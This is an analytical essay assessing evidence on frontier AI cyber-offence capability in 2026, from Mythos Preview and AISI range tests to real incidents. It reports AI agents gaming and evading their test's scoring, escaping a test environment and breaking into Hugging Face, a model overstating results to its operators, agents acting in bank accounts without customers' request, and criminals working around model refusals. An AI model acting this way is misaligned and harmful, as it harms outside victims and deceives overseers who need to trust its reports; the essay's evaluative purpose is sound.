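*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) set out Anthropic's technical case for restricting the model. It claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic withheld the details, but it had outside contractors check 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

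The claim about exploit development was more surprising, because a month earlier Anthropic had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

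The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the next day in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He objected that Anthropic had switched off important protections in its demonstration, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors.

He was right about the protections in the Firefox experiment. Browsers run the code on web pages inside a *sandbox*, which stops a successful attack on that code from reaching the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that their test version of Firefox had no such sandbox and lacked other defences. The 181 successes were therefore not 181 ways to take over somebody's computer. But the same article reported a different browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the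 operating system's. Anthropic published only a digital fingerprint of its browser exploits, which lets readers confirm later that the company had the file in April but did not let them examine the exploit at the time.

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport thought the news coverage had mistaken a familiar ability for a new one. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, he noted that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 exploitable flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which he called solid incremental progress. The failure rate, however, fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Whether that is a small step depends on how hard the remaining tasks are and whether a score of 100% is possible.

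Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, was sceptical mainly about the novelty of Claude Mythos and the motive for announcing it. Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* quotes him as calling the announcement "very much a PR play", but also saying that AI systems were already "superhumanly good" at finding, exploiting and patching flaws. He thought a major change in attacks was certain, though it might have come six months earlier or might come six months later. In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, an interview on his website, he said that many smaller models were just as capable. Ziyauddin (2026), in *'Mythos Drama'*, reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the affair as "BS from self-delusion".

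When these critics said that cheaper models could do the same, they relied heavily on one experiment by the security company AISLE, so they had less independent evidence than their number suggests. LeCun was replying to a post by AISLE, and Schneier cited the company's results. Newport counted the experiment twice. As a reader pointed out under his article, he mistook a summary of it by the head of Hugging Face for a separate study.

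### What small models could do

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the code containing each one, and asked eight small or cheap models whether the code had a security problem. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, detected the simpler flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, another recovered part of it, and a third declared the code secure.

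One objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part of discovery by choosing the code. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* contrasted searching a haystack for a needle with searching two pieces of straw. In its question about OpenBSD, AISLE also hinted at which behaviour to consider. Fort acknowledged that he had not tested whether models could find the flaws from scratch, but argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search in much the same way.

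The small models also raised false alarms. Fort showed six models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. At that rate, a model checking 10,000 sound pieces of code would raise nearly 6,700 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since repaired code looks a lot like the flawed original, but even a much lower rate would leave programmers with many false alarms to check.

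AISLE's next experiment answered part of the haystack objection. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file of a program to a cheap model, which then reviews its own findings several times. Fort ran it on the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, mostly with the smallest model OpenAI then sold. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the automatic review. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 most promising and found several real ones, including a 26-year-old memory error whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. All of AISLE's scans and comparisons that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees. However, Fort expected the method to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE had found in other ways.

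The security firm Semgrep got a very different result when it gave several models the right files and told them to find vulnerabilities, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone whom organisations pay to break into their systems). None of the models, which included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, identified either of the two showcased flaws. GPT-5.4 had found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts with AISLE's scanner, so Semgrep's result doesn't prove that the older models lacked the ability. It does suggest that they needed more help than Mythos Preview, which had found both flaws when told little more than to look for a vulnerability.

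AISLE has a commercial reason to say that the system around a model matters more than the model. The penetration tester adds that Schneier apparently advises the company, according to LinkedIn. Anthropic has an equally clear interest in the opposite conclusion. Readers can examine AISLE's evidence directly, because Fort published the models' full answers and released the scanner.

The experiments are good evidence for what Schneier and Marcus say about finding vulnerabilities. AISI got a similar result when it tried several frontier models on a test version of one of its own systems, and every model found weaknesses worth patching. But Fort never asked a small model to build a working exploit. He only asked how one might do it, and he conceded that a model like Mythos is set apart by its ability to actually build one. LeCun therefore went well beyond the evidence he was responding to when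 he dismissed the whole affair.

AISI's later comparison of open and closed models shows how far Marcus's point about open-weight models extends. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks and about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6 and nearly seven months after Opus 4.5. So more than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, open-weight models had caught up with the models that preceded it. AISI would not predict whether they would also match Mythos Preview's jump in ability.

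### Whether the model was ahead of the trend

The first independent results came within a week of the announcement. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. On Cooling Tower, a range that represents industrial equipment, it got stuck in the office computers and never reached the machinery.

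AISI's range had no defenders watching the network and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have. Mythos Preview started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended companies once it had been given access to their networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

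GPT-5.5 then seemed to show that Anthropic had been too cautious. OpenAI had made the model publicly available, and it scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. If the public could already use a model this good without disaster, Anthropic seemed to have little reason to withhold its own.

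Part of the explanation is that people were comparing GPT-5.5 with two different versions of Mythos Preview. Developers save versions of a model, called *checkpoints*, as training proceeds. Epoch AI found that some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, which really was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the companies in Anthropic's programme received a stronger one. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported tests of a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

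The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in more than a third of such comparisons. The exploit benchmark results and the completion of Cooling Tower, which every earlier model had failed, make a real improvement more likely.

The other source of confusion was *saturation*. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. The maximum may be well below 100%, because some tasks contain mistakes that make them impossible. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-suite tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. The tests were too easy to reveal a difference in ability, so critics who took such similar scores as proof of similar ability were mistaken, as was anyone who took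 a nearly perfect score as proof of a leap.

Epoch AI tried to get around the problem by combining about 15 benchmarks, including new and harder ones, into a single index. Most of them measure exploit development. Epoch fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025 and checked how far above the line each model was. The stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

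The two intervals overlap, so the index alone does not prove that Mythos Preview was the better model. The difference is clearer on ExploitBench. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos Preview gained the highest degree of control on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. For exploit development, Marcus and Newport were therefore wrong to call the progress merely incremental. But a lead of 7 months is modest in absolute terms. At the earlier pace, some model would have reached the same level by about November 2026.

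Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding software flaws. The companies in Anthropic's programme reported far more flaws than before, while the maintainer of curl, a heavily checked program, credited Mythos Preview with only one. Neither observation is a fair comparison of models. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much searching. The security company XBOW, which had early access, did judge Mythos Preview substantially better at spotting possible flaws when it could read the source code. Epoch AI thought the practical gain was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. That could still matter a lot, because programmers spend so much time checking reports.

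### Harder targets in late 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability under its own safety framework. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, soon reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. The challenges used real, current software and devices, and the testers had not planted any flaws in them.

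| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings did not match the model's performance. More importantly, Astra discovered flaws that nobody had reported and built working exploits for them, so it was probably not just reproducing old examples. In one case it took control of part of a common browser, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox, as Anthropic had in April. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

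Irregular also tests whether a model can carry out a long attack from beginning to end. Mythos Preview had completed 29.2% of its runs on this benchmark, according to figures Epoch AI collected. Astra averaged 59%. Irregular told Epoch AI that results for different companies' models can be compared.

Critics of the April tests fairly complained that AISI's network was too easy. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the new network's defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that Zero Energy had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that network, no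 route that its designers had deliberately left open.

GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research part of the network in all 12 of its attempts, which would be very unlikely if its true success rate on this network were below about 78%. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short one more, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models planned experiments, combined what they learned from different machines and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

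The result considerably weakens the objection that models succeed only when testers switch the protections off, but doesn't fully answer it. AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the newest security updates. A setup mistake also gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords. AISI plans to correct this and to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

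AISI had also removed the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the test measured what the models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* reports. Those protections will be of limited help if open-weight models gain similar cyber abilities, which Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects to happen during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

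Zero Energy also differs from a typical company network. It is small, has no real users or outdated equipment, and doesn't rely on the online services that most organisations use to manage passwords and accounts. Some of these differences could make a real attack harder, but old and forgotten machines usually make it easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's comment that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British business networks by themselves. He also warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

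The largest gap in the evidence is how the models would perform against active defenders. Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and ready to shut them out. A typical run by the faster model lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to react but leave almost none for a company that checks its alarms the next morning. The models might also act more carefully, and take longer, if an alarm could end the attack. In Irregular's separate test of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though success on Irregular's long attacks had more than doubled between the two models.

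## Cyberattacks and vulnerabilities observed outside the laboratory

Real networks have the defenders, users and outdated machines that AISI's simulated networks lacked. Outsiders can learn about real networks from counts of newly found software flaws and from reports of break-ins. Both record real events, but it is often hard to tell how much a model contributed, because nobody can rerun the same month without AI for comparison.

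### Serious flaws at 21 organisations

When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, the maker usually registers it in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. To see what happened when companies began checking their software with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Epoch AI counted the flaws rated high or critical that 21 notable organisations registered. In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced the model, the count was 142% above its 2025 baseline. In May it was 262% above, or about 3.6 times the baseline.

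Epoch AI expected the counts to keep growing, because flaws reach the catalogue some time after their discovery. Given this delay, some of the flaws that companies in Anthropic's programme registered in April may have come from work done before they received the model on 7 April.

The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's offer of free use and OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, had both increased the money available for searches. As an invented example, suppose a company used to run 1,000 searches a month and found 10 serious flaws. If free credits let it run 3,000 searches with its old model, it might find 30. To find 36, which would match May's increase, it would need a model only a fifth better. This calculation favours the sceptics, because the easiest flaws are found first and the third thousand searches would probably turn up fewer than the first thousand.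 Giving an old model and a new one the same budget and the same code could settle the matter, but Epoch AI found no public comparison of that kind.

The companies' accounts suggest a real improvement but don't measure it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw. Amazon's cloud division thought it was better than earlier models, even on some of Amazon's most thoroughly tested code. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but the estimate included OpenAI's models. These companies had conflicts of interest, since they had received free access and some of them sell security products.

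The most discouraging result for Anthropic came from curl, a heavily checked tool that programmers use to transfer data over the internet. Mythos Preview found only one flaw in it, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly tried several AI scanners already, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had.

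Epoch AI inferred that earlier AI systems had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. Curl may also have had few serious flaws left to find, in which case even a far better model would have looked unimpressive. Either way, curl is a poor guide to the software that runs a hospital's appointments or a town's water pumps, which has rarely been checked as closely. The result gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's hope that defenders can use AI to get ahead of attackers, since a stronger model may find little to exploit in a program that people have checked hard enough for long enough.

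### One month after the announcement

By 20 May, fears that Mythos would dramatically increase hacking were "looking overstated", according to Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the wider reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its real-world effects. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that most threats still involved no AI. Criminals were already carrying out ransomware attacks, locking victims' files and demanding payment, in less than an hour.

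The absence of a wave of Mythos attacks in May is weak evidence about how dangerous the model is. Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations, most of them defenders, so few criminals could have used it. One would expect no such wave even if the model were extremely dangerous.

The people Reuters interviewed made a better argument, that finding flaws was no longer the hard part. A researcher with early access said that AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with" for months, if not years. Organisations struggled to confirm which reports were real, decide which mattered most, and repair the flaws without breaking something else. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was a turning point in discovery, but it is not reassuring, because if repairs are the bottleneck, every additional flaw that an attacker can find stays open for longer.

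The same researcher acknowledged that Mythos Preview could find more than its predecessors with a less carefully written request, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. The model still required enough computing power to limit who could run it, but Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected that limit to disappear "pretty quickly". On 11 May, nine days before the article appeared, Google announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover a previously unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale.

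The Reuters interviews therefore support a narrower conclusion than the headline. Practitioners thought politicians had exaggerated how suddenly things would change, and some also thought organisations were badly prepared for the change already under way. In June, Epoch AI likewise concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were more than hype. It expected that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

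### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, five months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used an earlier version of Claude for espionage. Anthropic said the group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

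Senator Chris Murphy quickly reacted by calling for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into adopting rules that would shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In *regulatory capture*, firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

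LeCun's charge concerns Anthropic's motives, so it could be correct even if Anthropic described every detail of the attack accurately. He was not neutral either, since he still worked for Meta, which had built much of its AI strategy on open-weight models and stood to lose from restrictions on them. Anthropic's incentives were mixed, because the report made Claude look powerful but also revealed that foreign spies had been using it.

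A more technical objection is that a percentage of "the work" means little without a unit. If a person makes five decisions and an AI system carries out 5,000 small operations, the AI has performed 99.9% of the actions, yet the person may have made every choice that mattered. Anthropic's own account partly supported this objection. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

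Security researchers also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that companies normally share after an attack, such as the addresses of the computers involved. Other organisations use these to find out whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic did not name the victims either, and it held the conversations between the operators and the model on its own servers, so outsiders could check very little about how the AI had behaved.

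Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months after Anthropic's report, got halfway through AISI's simulated attack on a company network by itself, on average. That makes it easier to believe that an earlier model did much of the work Anthropic described with people supervising it, but it does not confirm the 80 to 90% figure.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. Outsiders had much better grounds for believing this account than Anthropic's, because the victim reported the intrusion first. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced that it suspected an AI agent before knowing whose it was, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. OpenAI accepted responsibility the following week.

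*OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) summarises two reports that OpenAI published in August, one of its own and one by METR and Redwood Research. According to the reports, more than 1,200 agents coordinated with one another, more than 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. The investigators concluded that the agents had already found ways to cheat on the test they were taking, and were mainly trying to learn how to interfere with the automatic scoring so that it would not expose them. People had first assumed that the agents wanted the answers to the test.

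Many people doubted that the incident meant much. The technology journalist Casey Newton collected their arguments in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, where he disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. One reader on Bluesky called the story "basically a marketing pitch", since OpenAI depends on investors and had just told them its unreleased model was extraordinarily powerful. Newton replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, harmed one of its own partners and failed to notice for days, and that law enforcement had become involved. He gave more weight to the suggestion that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability, but doubted that any benefit could outweigh the damage of having a product that might attack other companies.

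Newton's argument depends on a guess about what investors find attractive, and investors have overlooked serious problems before. Hugging Face's own detection of the attack is stronger evidence that it was not staged. To stage it, OpenAI would have needed either Hugging Face's cooperation or a willingness to commit a serious crime for publicity, so there is little reason to think it made the incident up. It is harder to rule out that OpenAI later tried to turn the incident to its advantage, but that would not change what the models did.

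Other critics objected to the way people talked about the agents. "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action," one Bluesky user told Newton. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, similarly told NPR that people had decided to switch off some of the models' safeguards and had instructed them to look for complex ways of attacking a system. Cools thought that describing the result as an AI "going rogue" took some of the pressure off the company.

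Newton agreed that OpenAI was responsible, but he did not think this made the models any easier to control. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told NPR that the attack on Hugging Face showed the highest level of autonomy anyone had seen in a language model's cyber operations. As far as he could tell, the agents had decided on their own to attack.

Cools and Shea-Blymyer disagree less than they appear to, because one is discussing intent and the other capability. A person can believe that a language model has no desires or understanding and still accept that several hundred copies of one broke into a company without anyone choosing the target. Newton noted that the victim of such an attack is unlikely to care whether the attacker is sentient.

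An AI agent's intent, or its equivalent, matters for predicting the next incident. If the agents attacked an outside company only because OpenAI had told them to behave like attackers and had loosened their safeguards, a business that uses a similar model to sort invoices faces little risk. If they would go to comparable lengths for any difficult goal, the risk is much wider. The Hugging Face incident doesn't show which is true, because the agents that chose an unauthorised target had also been instructed to attack.

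Another of Newton's readers dismissed the attack as a product of training data, since the model had learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Newton thought it fair to assume that training data influences what models do, but argued that people should worry more if science fiction about AI is self-fulfilling. On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel exaggerated when he described the agents' exchanges as the work of several AI "civilizations". Critics told him that such language distracted from OpenAI's poor security. Kahn conceded that the metaphor was imprecise but thought it helped people without technical training understand what had happened.

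Poor security is the most substantial deflationary explanation. Gary Marcus, who in April had called the alarm over Mythos Preview overblown, put much of the blame on OpenAI in Brangham and Norris's PBS NewsHour segment of 31 August, calling the company's monitoring "very weak". One of the agents had written that its actions were arguably unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had followed this up. He considered the agents "fundamentally not actually that smart", because developers could not simply tell them to avoid causing harm and expect them to understand.

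Marcus saw failings at OpenAI, but he also said the systems were clearly "getting stronger and more powerful", partly because developers now make them keep trying until something works. He thought that running more agents increased the risk, even if each had only a shallow grasp of its task. In April, by contrast, he had stressed how small the improvement was. He still doubts machine understanding, but now concedes that an attacker may not need much of it.

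The target may also have been easier than most. Willison (2026) quotes the software developer Martin Alderson in *The first known runaway AI agent*. Alderson pointed out that Hugging Face's business involves running models and code from strangers, which gives an intruder many more places to attack. He also suggested that OpenAI failed to notice because it was probably running a huge number of tests at once, on several versions of the model, with almost no limit on how long each could continue.

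Weak monitoring explains why the agents continued for so long, but not how they broke into another company that had its own security staff. Better supervision at OpenAI would probably have ended the attack early, but less capable models would probably not have got far enough to need stopping. The important question for a catastrophic scenario is how often an attacker would have both a capable model and no supervisor, and a criminal who runs agents deliberately has no reason to stop them.

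Some of the details remain uncertain because OpenAI limited the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI's offices, and could examine the attack on Hugging Face but not the earlier escape from the test environment. OpenAI did not let them use the unreleased model that was mainly responsible, and about 10% of the agents' records no longer existed. The rest were so long that the investigators had to use other AI models to read them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that these analyses were often wrong or missed important points. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared the arrangement to an aircraft manufacturer deciding what crash investigators may look at. These gaps make it harder to explain why the agents behaved as they did, but they cast much less doubt on whether the break-in happened.

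### Agents and criminals in bank accounts

In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that several of the largest US banks had detected unauthorised agents inside their customers' accounts. The report seemed to confirm that AI agents were now attacking the financial system. The same day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Breaking news* that banks were "taking hits from AI agents" and mentioned the story alongside the attack on Hugging Face.

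Most of the agents had not broken in, because customers had given their user names and passwords to an AI assistant. Sharing them breached the banks' terms but was otherwise much like giving them to a relative. Mills said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that the agents were not hacking accounts or emptying them. David Sacks, who has often argued that others exaggerate the dangers of AI, concluded that most of the activity was "in no way" a cyberattack, and the reporter who broke the story agreed with him.

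In a smaller number of more troubling cases, agents appeared to take actions that no customer had requested, such as telephoning a bank to complain without asking the account holder. One executive told Mills that the bank had difficulty telling whether a customer had authorised an agent or it had got into the account some other way. If a bank cannot tell the difference, the fact that it has reported no attack is weak evidence that none occurred. In late November, Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) found that no bank had suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face, although the banks had restricted what their own agents could reach and how long they could run.

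The deflationary reading of the bank story was largely right, and Marcus, a sceptic of AI's abilities, had made the story sound worse than it was. He expects language models to cause a lot of harm because he doubts that they understand what they do. People with a low opinion of a technology may be quicker than its admirers to believe that it has gone wrong.

The security company Straiker reported in October that a group had used agents running on Claude, Grok and Kimi against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. The agents allegedly collected passwords and got into bank accounts with little human help, and when the models refused a request, the criminals used attack code they already had. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* noted that 400 was the number of targets, and that nobody had independently verified the findings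 across all of them. Straiker sells protection against this sort of attack, so it benefits from the publicity. But part of its account has some outside support, because Anthropic reportedly investigated and cancelled the group's access.

Marcus concluded that attackers don't need the newest models to do damage, and that rules covering only frontier models would miss them. The Latin American case fits his argument if Straiker is right. Anthropic could cut off the group's access to Claude, but Kimi's developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, has released the weights of a recent version for anyone to run.

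The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that in November CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, warned that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. The term "AI-assisted" covers both a criminal who has a chatbot correct the grammar in a fraudulent email and one who leaves an agent to run the whole theft. Only the second would be close to an autonomous attack.

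Meanwhile, *„Cod roșu” pe Wall Street*, from the Romanian news channel Antena 3, reported that AI had helped uncover serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that hundreds of millions of websites rely on. It did not report an attack, but it quoted a member of Anthropic's security staff who expected matters to get considerably worse before they improved. If that account is accurate, the flaws were much more important than the one in curl, but people disclosed them so that website owners could protect themselves.

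### The warning about cryptography

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director stated jointly that American AI companies had recently made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. *Cryptography* is the use of mathematics to scramble information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it protects almost everything people do online. The agencies would not describe the discoveries, but said they did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

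The agencies did not name the systems concerned, but they expected AI's abilities to spread to criminals and foreign adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). In a separate notice, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to *post-quantum* cryptography, designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

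Sceptics had a strong case against the most alarming interpretations. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt the new methods quickly. The agencies had also denied an immediate and widespread threat, so these experts were contradicting the public reaction more than the official statement.

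Some of the confusion came from a separate announcement two days earlier, when Anthropic published a theoretical attack, discovered with unreleased Claude models, on the mathematics of *lattices*, which some of the new post-quantum standards rely on. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the attack is a method for quantum computers and that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assesses research in the field, considered such threats largely hypothetical for now. Anthropic said that its results had no practical consequences for current security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

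Matishak and Martin could not determine whether the government's warning referred to this work. The NSA mentioned several companies, and it left the lattice-based standards unchanged, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought they were broken. In its guidance, the NSA also told operators of national security systems to remove several older methods that it had never approved for that use, but it did not claim that anyone had broken those methods.

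There are signs that the agencies knew of something more serious than they revealed. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying after a private briefing, "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet." Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare. Eight large technology companies, including rivals such as Google and OpenAI, supported the government's advice. This evidence makes it likely that the discoveries are real, but it doesn't let outsiders judge how dangerous they are.

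Even a distant threat to cryptography can justify early action. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. If someone breaks an encryption method in 2031, stored copies of diplomatic cables and medical records sent with it in 2026 become readable too, and no update can protect them. Replacing an encryption method also takes far longer than repairing a single program. President Trump's order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to switch their most important systems, and until 2035 to switch the rest.

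The episode also exposes a weakness in predictions about what AI will not do. The main cyber tests of 2026 measured whether models could find and exploit mistakes in software, so they would have given little warning of an advance in the mathematics behind encryption. Mowshowitz argued that anyone who claims to have a complete list of AI's future abilities is "reasoning from a bad premise". He is right, but his argument doesn't help us decide which unlisted ability to prepare for.

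### How often attacks occur, and whether defenders keep up

Nobody knows how many cyberattacks AI systems carry out, and some kinds are more likely than others to become public. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign because the operators were using its service, Hugging Face detected an intruder, and Straiker found a database that the criminals had assembled. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company, and the victim may detect the break-in without being able to tell whether a person or a program was in control. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent attacks that use closed models relative to those that use open ones.

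If researchers know of five serious attacks in which AI did most of the work, the true total could be about ten or about 250, depending on whether half of such attacks become public or only one in 50. An increase to ten reports the following year might mean only that investigators had started to look for AI. Counts can also be too high. Marcus listed an October attack on refrigeration systems in France among his examples, though he said only that agents "may" have played a part.

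A similar problem affects the Hugging Face incident. Estimating the chance that a test ends in a real attack requires knowing how many comparable tests ended without one. OpenAI may have run thousands, but companies do not publish that number. A single freak accident is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic and Meta have also had incidents.

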